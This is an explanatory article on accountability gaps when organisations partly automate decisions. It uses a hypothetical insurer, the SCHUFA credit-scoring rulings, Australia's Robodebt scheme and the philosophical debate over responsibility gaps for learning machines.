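# Accountability gaps in organisations that partly automate decisions

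## Decision chains, partial automation and accountability

When an organisation makes a wrong decision, customers, regulators and courts usually expect somebody to know what happened and have to answer for it. An accountability gap exists when there is no such person or body. The problem is older than computers, because large organisations have always divided decisions among many people. It takes a new form when insurers, banks, hospitals and public offices give parts of a decision to software, including artificial intelligence (AI), and leave the rest to staff.

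A decision chain is the sequence of steps through which an organisation reaches, carries out and reviews a decision. Each step, called a phase, is intake, analysis, recommendation, approval, execution or review. At a handoff, the result of one phase goes to the next person, team, company or system. Under partial automation, software performs some phases and people perform others. Under full automation, no person acts on the individual case between intake and execution, although someone may hear an appeal afterwards.

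### An insurer with 1,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 household claims a day, mostly for losses such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles. A claimant fills in an online form and uploads photographs, and software reads both and looks up the policy. A scoring program then scores how likely the claim is to be fraudulent or outside the policy. The software recommends payment or refusal based on that score and rules the insurer chose. An employee, the reviewer, checks the recommendation before it takes effect and either approves or changes it. The payment system sends the money or a refusal letter, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a different employee. The company that sold the scoring program to the insurer is the provider, and the insurer, which uses the program in its own work, is the deployer.

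A single number would be a poor measure of how automated the insurer's process is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate independently and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The insurer's phases correspond to these functions as follows.

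| Phase | What happens at the insurer | Who or what does it | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The form, photographs and policy come together in one file | Claimant and software | Acquiring information |
| Analysis | The scoring program rates the claim | Software | Analysing information |
| Recommendation | The software proposes payment or refusal | Software | Selecting a decision |
| Approval | The reviewer accepts or changes the proposal | Person | Selecting a decision |
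| Execution | The payment system sends money or a letter | Software | Carrying out the decision |
| Review | Another employee hears the appeal | Person | All four again, for one claim |

Recommendation and approval belong to the same function, so a program and a person share the selection, and the table cannot show which of them makes the choice. Appeal does not match any one of the four functions. It is easier to think of it as a small, new decision chain in which someone gathers the facts again, weighs them and chooses.

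Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it. Before the insurer bought its software, an employee read and assessed claims. The reviewer now assesses the software's recommendations, which is a different task even if the job title is the same.

Management researchers divide the process into similar stages. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis questioned 122 senior professionals in large Italian organisations about their use of AI, and sorted the answers into preparation, evaluation, decision-making and implementation. They define preparation as opening up the options, evaluation as narrowing them, decision-making as committing the organisation to one option with a stated rationale, and implementation as putting that option into effect and following the results. Partial automation can easily lose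 the rationale, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" commits the insurer even if the reviewer can't give a reason for approving.

### Very different arrangements under one name

An outsider therefore learns little from the label "partly automated". The insurer could let the software pay every claim under €500 without review and send the rest to reviewers, so the same department would use both full and partial automation. Approval can also work in different ways that hardly show on an organisation chart. If each payment or refusal needs the reviewer's agreement, a distracted reviewer delays it, but if it goes out unless the reviewer objects within an hour, a distracted reviewer lets the software's recommendation through. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) counts recommendations that take effect by default as one of the ways authorisation fails.

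Interviews with people who work alongside such systems bring out how far the arrangements diverge. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, spoke to 16 workers in the United States and asked who issued the consequential decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the results. They found AI in three positions:

- As an assistant, it suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies to doctors, who made the final call and expected to overrule it at times.
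- As an arbiter, it approved or denied loans, and bank staff passed the result on to customers.
- As a manager, it assigned shifts or recommended a course of action that staff were expected to follow.

A recruiting director in the last of these positions said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The director still had the formal power to choose, but the burden of using it was different from the doctors'.

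The study covered only five or six people in each field. Each position appeared in only one field, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of working in a hospital or a bank. It is still enough to show that the arrangements differ, and the insurer could adopt any of them with the same software. It could leave reviewers free to disagree, or require a written justification for every disagreement. It could also remove their power to change anything and have them telephone claimants with the result, which would be full automation even though every claimant spoke to a person.

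### What accountability consists of

People often call an organisation "accountable" just to praise it for behaving openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can hold another to account. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that his definition of the mechanism has become a common starting point for writing about AI. The definition comes from his article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

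The actor can be a person or an organisation, so at the insurer it might be the reviewer, the head of claims or the company itself. The scoring program cannot be the actor. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) compare being accountable with being a company director, a status that exists only because an institution confers it. Institutions confer accountability on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences.

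The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes the account. For a refused claim, it could be the head of claims, the claimant, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. A forum need not be the actor's employer or have delegated anything to the actor, and courts usually have not delegated anything. Forums also differ in what they ask. The head of claims may ask why a file took two days, while a court asks whether the policy covered the damage.

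Explanation requires the actor to give an account to a particular forum and to feel obliged to do so, though the obligation can be informal. Releasing information is not enough, since a web page about how the insurer scores claims does not explain any one refusal. Questioning requires that the forum can challenge the account, which a claimant cannot do when the letter comes from an address that accepts no replies. Judgement is the forum's verdict on the conduct, and it can be favourable.

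Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because without that possibility an account is only information that the actor chose to share. The forum does not have to punish anyone. Bovens prefers the term "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without formal power to punish, and because someone other than the forum may impose the consequence.

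*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out a different definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. Under it, the forum may sanction an actor for failing to inform or explain, but sanctions for the conduct itself are a separate matter. An insurer that fully and frankly explained a terrible refusal to the ombudsman would therefore have met all its accountability obligations. Bovens's definition seems to fit automated decisions better, because a claimant with a flooded kitchen wants more than a good explanation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which compares several definitions, also lists demanding changes and providing redress among the forum's powers.

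Bovens's definition also excludes transparency, and control in the wider sense of directing behaviour in advance, though people often call both accountability. Publishing the scoring rules may help a forum, but it does not guarantee that any forum will examine them. An insurer that pays reviewers by the number of files they close controls them quite effectively without asking them to justify their decisions.

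### Cause, role, blame and liability

The word "responsible" has several related meanings, and a single bad decision can show how they differ. Suppose a claimant reports a burst pipe and the intake software misreads the date, so that the damage appears to predate the policy. The claim gets a high score, the software recommends refusal, the reviewer approves the refusal, and the claimant is notified by letter.

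Something contributes causally to an outcome if it made a difference to that outcome. The misread date and the reviewer's approval both contributed to the refusal. Software or a smudged photograph can also be a cause in this sense, but neither deserves blame for it.

Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The head of claims has a duty to keep intake data accurate, even when every date in it is correct.

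Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. A reviewer who saw the correct date on the plumber's invoice but approved the refusal anyway to meet a target deserves some blame. It is harder to judge a reviewer who trusted the score and never opened the invoice. This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a software suggestion despite available evidence against it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. For example, an insurer owes money for a pipe its policy covers, even if everyone in the building worked with care.

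Accountability means, for example, that the head of claims must explain a refused claim to the ombudsman, answer questions and bear the consequences of the finding. This can be entirely appropriate even if they never saw the file and did nothing wrong.

Some papers don't separate the terms this way. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats liability as one part of accountability, and *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats accountability as a combination of responsibility, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Separating the terms is useful in practice because the insurer could settle the burst-pipe claim within a week without knowing why it had refused it, and the next claimant with a misread date would get the same refusal letter.

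### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when a forum can find no actor who can both explain an outcome and be obliged to answer for it. Many actors may be able to explain the outcome, and the forum may be able to oblige many others to answer for it, so identifying an expert or a person in charge does not rule out a gap.

The definition is narrower than the "responsibility gap" that philosophers discuss. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) observes that this phrase covers several questions, from who is to blame for a harm to who must account for it to the public.

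Whether a gap exists also depends on the forum. The head of claims can get an answer from the insurer's data analyst, but the claimant has no way to reach the analyst. If the claimant takes the insurer to court, the company as a whole becomes the actor, and it can send the analyst to explain. Bovens notes that courts often treat an organisation as a single actor, which avoids the problem of many hands, the difficulty of working out who contributed what. This helps much less when another company holds the knowledge needed to explain the decision.

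*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* argues that answerability should be in proportion to influence and control, and that making an executive reconstruct every operation of a model would not be feasible and might not be informative. To explain the decision on the burst pipe, someone would need to know only that the form gave a date in January and the policy began in February. The claimant could check and dispute those dates, whereas "Your claim scored 87" would give them nothing to dispute.

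In one form of accountability gap, the people who can explain a decision don't have to answer to the person it affects. For example, engineers at the company that provides an insurer's scoring system may know exactly which inputs raised a claimant's score. But their company's contract is with the insurer, so they have no duty to the claimant unless the law imposes one.

In the other form, someone must answer for a decision but cannot explain it. The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in this position. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker told them. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and one denied. He could tell them only that he did not know why. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* gives the example of a poorly trained personnel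 officer who does not understand the limits of the software behind a promotion decision. Even a truthful account from her would not explain the result.

Some of the bank staff also had little means of correcting the system when they believed it had overlooked a medical bankruptcy or a natural disaster. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. This defect is separate from the gap, because a reviewer might fully understand why a score is wrong and have to answer for the refusal, yet have no way to stop it.

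Both forms of the gap appeared in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German credit case that reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

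European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have this information but no duty to provide it, and the lender could not provide it because it did not have it.

The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection, according to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a summary by the law firm TLT. The court also gave weight to the fact that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". It ruled that assigning someone a score can itself be a decision, Verfassungsblog (2023) reports. That brought SCHUFA under the rules on automated decisions, so the duty to explain fell on the company that knew how the score was produced.

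## How responsibility breaks up between phases

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. His article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, rejected two common answers. The hierarchical answer holds whoever is highest in the chain of command responsible. Thompson objected that this person may have had little to do with the outcome, and that a leader who accepts "full responsibility" may be performing a ritual that ends the questioning. The collective answer holds everyone responsible, or the organisation as a whole, and so treats the official who pushed a policy through the same as the one who argued against it. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed to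 the result by act or omission, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

In an office that runs on paper, tracing responsibility for a decision is slow but usually possible, because an investigator can follow the file from desk to desk and ask each person what they did with it. Software makes this harder, partly because some of the people who shape a decision never see the case. An analyst who sets a cut-off score in March can help to refuse a claim in October without knowing that the claimant exists. Often only a number passes from one phase to the next. A reviewer can ask a colleague what a note in the file meant, but has nobody to ask about a score of 87. Some of the people involved also work for other companies. Thompson treated ignorance as a possible excuse, and here it becomes normal, since each person can do their own job carefully and still know very little about the phases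 before and after it.

### What goes wrong at the insurer

Some of the best descriptions of these handoffs come from the Dutch public sector. For *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms there, for an hour each. Ten of their projects were in social services, where the software predicted either fraud or a need for help, and one was in education. The insurer from the earlier example could face nearly every difficulty the interviewees described.

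One way responsibility breaks up is through the loss of context at a handoff. Suppose the insurer's intake software reads a smudged date on a plumber's invoice with only 60% confidence and passes it on without the confidence figure. The scoring program treats the date as a fact and produces a high score, and the reviewer sees the score but not the date. By then nobody looking at the claim can tell that the case against it depends on a guess. One of the Dutch interviewees raised a similar problem with the term "true positive", the label for a correct fraud alert. The person flagged might be a fraudster, or might simply have been unable to fill in the forms properly. The developer may know that the label covers both, but an inspector who receives a list of names may not.

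A recommendation can also turn into a decision as it passes between phases. The scoring program's output means roughly "look at this one". The reviewer, who has 200 files to get through, reads it as "refuse". The employee who hears the appeal then finds a file marked "refused, suspected fraud" and assumes a colleague reached that finding after careful thought. No one decided that the claimant was dishonest, but by the third phase everyone acts as if someone had. "People could trust the model blindly and mistake it for a decision-making tool," one developer told Dankloff and colleagues. An adviser on another project was unsure whether inspectors understood why the software had flagged certain cases.

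Thresholds cause a less visible problem when one team sets them and another applies them. Suppose the insurer's data team chooses a cut-off at which the software recommends refusing 100 of the day's 1,000 claims. The team knows that about 40 of those 100 will be honest, but accepts this because a reviewer will examine each one. The head of claims allows two minutes per file, assuming the data team has set the cut-off to catch only clear cases. Each choice would be defensible if the assumption behind it were true. Together they could lead the insurer to refuse up to 40 honest claimants a day, and both teams could truthfully tell an investigator that they had relied on the other.

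Such choices often fall to technical staff. One Dutch developer said that the team defined its performance measures together with the municipality, but that two people on the team made the final selection. A programme manager said that the managers "rely on the technical teams' judgment" on error rates and bias. Dankloff and colleagues note that Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had already described in 2002 how automation moves discretion from the officials who formally hold it to system analysts and software designers.

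The provider of the scoring program divides responsibility further, because it controls the model but not its use. If it releases an update that raises scores slightly, the insurer will refuse more people at its old cut-off. The provider knows what changed in the model but doesn't see these refusals, while the insurer can't inspect the model and may not hold the logs that would show when the scores moved. "We don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results," said one Dutch developer, who also complained of not getting a clear answer about how the municipality planned to use them.

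Finally, some work is assigned to nobody. When the appeals employee finds that the software misread a date, they pay the claim and close the file, as their job requires. Their job doesn't include telling the intake team, so twenty appeals a month can succeed without anyone fixing the software, and claimants affected by the same error who don't appeal get nothing.

### How good the evidence is

Dankloff and colleagues counted how often interviewees mentioned each role and phase. Developers came up 189 times, end users 107 times and policymakers 92 times. Interviewees mentioned the evaluation of a system before launch 90 times and its monitoring afterwards only 10 times. This fits the view that nobody is responsible for monitoring, but the counts are a weak measure because they reflect how often people talked about a phase rather than how much work they did in it. The researchers also point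 out that a complaint about end users being missing from a phase counts as a mention of end users in that phase. They built a second, more descriptive model partly to get around this problem. They found their interviewees through a list of projects from the Dutch interior ministry and through personal referrals, and most of the 11 were developers, managers or advisers. The findings therefore reflect how handoffs look to the people who build and run such systems more than how they look to the inspectors and social workers who receive the results.

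The literature suggests that healthcare has similar problems. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews that literature and maps who answers to whom when a hospital uses AI. Two or three institutions are usually involved: whoever collects the data, the company that builds the model, and the hospital. Each answers to its own authorities, and no body oversees the whole chain. Handovers between them are unclear, and information is lost from one stage to the next. The framework adds a "problem of many eyes" to the problem of many hands, since several regulators each examine their own part.

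The doctor or nurse who makes the final decision is usually accountable for it, even though earlier phases have shaped it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Bagave and colleagues argue that holding clinicians solely accountable is unfair when they lack real control over the decision or cannot understand the basis for the AI's advice, and propose making clinicians and developers jointly accountable. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that their framework has no empirical grounding yet. It shows where accountability could fail in a process of this design, but does not measure how often it fails in hospitals.

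*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions. Their trust in AI depended partly on clear accountability, and their accounts suggested that hospitals need policies on how staff should use, document, challenge or override its output. Some of them were talking about tools they expected to use in future, so the interviews are evidence of clinicians' concerns, not of observed handoffs.

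*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a broader review, traces many later failures to the point when an organisation divides up tasks without making clear who has authority over what. It also warns that in systems with several AI agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can grow before any person sees it. Like the healthcare framework, it draws on other people's studies and adds no field data. Overall, there is decent evidence that practitioners meet these problems, but almost none on how many wrong decisions each one causes. Two well-documented cases show more clearly how these problems combine.

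### SCHUFA: one company scores and a bank decides

The SCHUFA case began in July 2018 with an application for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the applicant, OQ, applied to EasyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank, and had no record of missed payments.

SCHUFA handled the intake and analysis. It places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. For EasyCredit, it used a scorecard made for TeamBank that took account of TeamBank's own record of past defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. OQ's score was 85.96%. At the handoff to TeamBank, this became "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan.

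When OQ asked for reasons, SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. TeamBank told the data protection authority that it requested the score for every application but that the score was one factor among many, along with income and existing debts. Both statements might be true, and an applicant who believed both would conclude that nobody had made a decision about her. OQ asked the regional data protection commissioner to intervene, but the commissioner rejected her request in 2020.

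The legal question was which phase counted as the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU divided it into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The score significantly affected the person because, according to the German court's findings, banks drew "strongly" on it.

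Producing a score counts as an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in what the next company does, even if a bank employee signs the refusal afterwards. This closes much of the gap in which SCHUFA had the information but no duty to give it. The CJEU also saw a risk of circumvention. If scoring were only a preparatory act, splitting the process between two companies would get around the law, whether or not anybody intended it.

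SCHUFA faced much more than a duty to explain. The GDPR prohibits, in principle, solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards apply, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

That left open what an explanation has to contain. Another scoring case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), answered much of that question. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An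 Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, even though it had told her nothing more.

The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" matters because Dun & Bradstreet's account of the scoring did not match the result that the phone company had acted on. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since most people could not understand either.

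A company that wants to keep a trade secret confidential must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU held that EU law did not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access wherever a trade secret was at stake.

Following these two rulings, the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided OQ's case in late 2025, more than seven years after the bank turned her down. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used, rank them by their influence on her score and explain how changes to them would alter it. SCHUFA may keep its formulas secret. The court did not accept TeamBank's argument about other factors, since a lender that has a special scorecard made for one of its products evidently relies on it.

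However, the rulings create a new difficulty because SCHUFA's duties now depend on how others use its score. A person who wants an explanation from SCHUFA may first have to show how the bank used the score, which usually only the bank knows.

German courts soon disagreed about how much a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a Bayreuth court that presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded specific evidence about the individual refusal and dismissed the claims before them. In Austria, too, the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires an actual automated decision with a real effect on the person, rather than the mere possibility that a score affected them.

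Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the matter in October 2026 and set aside the judgments in four cases, which a court in Dresden must now hear again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, summarises the test as whether the contract decision of the company receiving the score depended decisively on it. SCHUFA does not have to give the four claimants any more information for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on questions of proof, reports Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the rulings set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the disputed model.

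SCHUFA's new score may do more for ordinary applicants than the litigation. It uses twelve criteria with published points, where the old system had more than 250 possible factors, and people can calculate it themselves. A new German law on scoring was also due to apply from November 2026, and the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) expects it to specify the transparency requirements (*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). Neither will show an applicant what a particular bank counts as a good score. The bank sets that threshold, so even a perfect explanation of the 85.96% score would not reveal it.

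### Robodebt: a scheme without its human step

In the SCHUFA case, one company had the knowledge and another made the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that responsibility can break up just as badly inside a single government. Robodebt is the popular name for a series of programmes, starting with a 2015 pilot, that the Department of Human Services used to recover supposed overpayments from people on social security. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments.

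The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual figures employers had reported to the tax office. The comparison was not new, but the steps that followed a mismatch changed, most of all in the online version that began in 2016.

| Phase | Before | Under the online scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Computers matched welfare and tax records | The same, for far more people |
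| Analysis | An officer looked into the mismatch and could ask employers for pay records | The recipient had to explain it online; failing that, software spread the annual income evenly over the year |
| Approval | The officer decided whether there was a debt | In many cases, nobody |
| Execution | The department recovered the debt | The department or private debt collectors recovered it |
| Review | Internal review, then a tribunal | The same |

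The central mistake was income averaging, which spread a person's income evenly across the year, even though Australian benefits depend on what the person earns in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and would calculate a debt.

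An officer with a payslip could have seen the mistake in minutes. The scheme removed that officer and left recipients to find the payslips themselves, sometimes years after the employment had ended. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Staff applied the faulty averaging rule by hand in the pilot, but they could never have done so on that scale.

The former judge Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, into Robodebt. The commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its account of who knew what is the most useful part of the report for understanding how responsibility became divided between phases.

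Officials at Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In early 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that reached the Cabinet stated that none was needed. The warning had disappeared at a handoff, and the Commission did not regard the omission as innocent. It found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question about the change, and that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

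The review phase corrected individual decisions but did not prompt the department to fix the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn of the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left the opinion in draft. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues and referring them to senior lawyers, in effect making someone responsible for that phase.

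By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. It repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action brought A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

Consequences for individuals came more slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotions, but the code allowed no sanction against those who had already left. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. After its watchdog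 criticised how it had handled that decision, it announced in February 2025 that it would investigate.

People who received debt notices in 2017 plainly faced an accountability gap. The call-centre staff who had to answer their questions could not justify the calculation, and the lawyers who could have told them it was unlawful did not have to respond to them. The gap largely closed for the Royal Commission, which could summon ministers and read internal emails. But this took a major public inquiry and several years, so the next person who receives a wrong letter cannot rely on it as a remedy.

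### Would one owner for the whole chain help?

A natural response is to name one person who answers for the decision chain from intake to review. Thompson's objection to a similar hierarchical answer was about moral blame, but a person can be obliged to explain a chain and correct its faults without being to blame for all of them. Whether naming an owner would help depends on which of the mechanisms is causing the gap.

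The case for a single owner is strongest for thresholds. If one person at the insurer approves both the cut-off and the time reviewers get per file, the two teams can no longer mistakenly rely on each other. That person would have to look at both numbers together, and would find it hard to overlook 40 honest claimants a day.

An owner can also reduce the loss of context by requiring that the 60% is passed on with the date and that the reviewer sees both. This mostly takes design work and money. But it only works for information that someone has thought to pass on, and the Dutch interviews suggest that developers and users often don't know what they need to tell each other.

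The owner has less power over recommendations that become decisions in practice. They can change the wording on the screen from "refuse" to "check the date of damage", and stop the appeals file from presenting a score as a finding. But a reviewer with two minutes per claim will probably still follow the software. The owner would have to pay for more review time, and may have promised the board savings.

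The owner has no authority over a supplier. TeamBank could not have ordered SCHUFA to reveal its weightings, and SCHUFA could not tell TeamBank how to use the score. A contract can help if the buyer is large enough to insist on access to information and notice of updates. Otherwise the law has to impose a duty on the company that has the knowledge, as the CJEU did. Another option is the joint accountability that Bagave and colleagues propose for clinicians and developers. Unless it specifies what each side must explain, however, it may lead to Thompson's collective answer, where everyone is responsible but no particular person has to reply.

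An owner of the whole chain is also responsible for the phases that nobody else owns, and at the insurer this might well be enough. The appeals team would send its results to the owner, who would notice twenty misread dates in a month and have the intake software fixed. In Robodebt, however, senior officials were part of the problem, because they did not act on legal advice and tribunal rulings that were available to them. An owner who stands to lose from bad news has a motive to avoid it, so the results of appeals should also go to somebody the owner does not control, such as a regulator or an independent board member.

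## Missing responsibility and misplaced blame

Making one person answer for a whole decision chain does not settle whether anybody deserves blame when the chain goes wrong. Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody does when the chain includes software that learns. If so, an organisation that blames its reviewer or head of claims may be treating that person unjustly, even when it is right to demand an explanation from them.

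### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens, because the manual gives the operator control over it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

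A machine that learns does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system properly, but the system has changed its own settings since then, and nobody chose to keep the executive waiting. The general argument goes like this:

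1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. For some of the things a learning machine does, neither its makers nor its users have enough knowledge or control.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
4. So for some of the things a learning machine does, nobody is morally responsible.

Matthias spends most of his article on the makers. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers can only test it. If it keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may no longer describe it. Because such a system improves by trial and error, its makers have to allow it some errors. Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer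 to the question of responsibility. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, that figure doesn't establish who is responsible for the one that left the executive waiting.

He also thinks that society cannot do without these machines. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) restates the result as a dilemma in which people either use learning machines and accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what the machines do, or give up the benefits.

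Matthias's argument only partly fits the insurer's scoring program. Suppose the program has learned from old files that claims with photographs taken at night are more often fraudulent. Nobody wrote that rule, and the data team may not know it exists. But if the provider updates the program only twice a year, it stays the same between updates, and the team can test each version on thousands of old claims before relying on it. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning as they run, which a scoring program doesn't have to do.

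Matthias also considered, in a footnote, whether a human expert could check each result and take responsibility for it. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. He dismissed the idea because the software was meant for places with no experts, and wrote that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available for every one. The insurer has a reviewer for every claim, but still wants the software because it makes each review quicker. Under partial automation, the argument therefore depends on whether the reviewer knows enough and can do enough to be responsible for the result.

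### Objections and replies

Some critics deny that responsibility requires so much knowledge and control. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate it. One of Tigard's reasons, as Giubilini (2025) explains in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, is that human decisions are opaque too. A doctor may have a bias she is unaware of, yet people still expect her to answer for her decisions. If she uses opaque software, she knows it is opaque and can take that into account when deciding whether to rely on it.

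Giubilini's article on medical AI also relies on the difference between being to blame and being answerable, using examples that the philosopher Maximilian Kiener discusses. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would have expected behind it owes neither, because people have no duty to guard against that. Doctors have a duty to prevent harm to their patients, so a doctor whose software misses a skin cancer must answer for it. She may have a good answer, such as that the software finds more cancers than she would.

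Giubilini also reports a reply by Lang and colleagues, who argue that this good answer assumes what is in dispute, because software can outperform a doctor and still fall short of the care she owes her patient. A second difficulty is that Matthias could accept almost everything in the lorry example, because his argument was mainly about blame. The example does show, however, that the insurer's reviewer cannot excuse a refusal to discuss a claim just by saying that the software produced the score.

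*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demanding answers as a way to find out who is responsible. That seems a sensible way to begin, but it achieved little when OQ tried it with SCHUFA, which said the bank was responsible.

Other critics accept the conditions but argue that somebody meets them. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee or limit the risks. She cannot control or predict it once it has left, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, because she controlled the decision to send it out. Königs concludes that gaps can arise only where nobody has been careless or malicious. Anyone who believes in them must then describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks nobody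 has described such conduct clearly.

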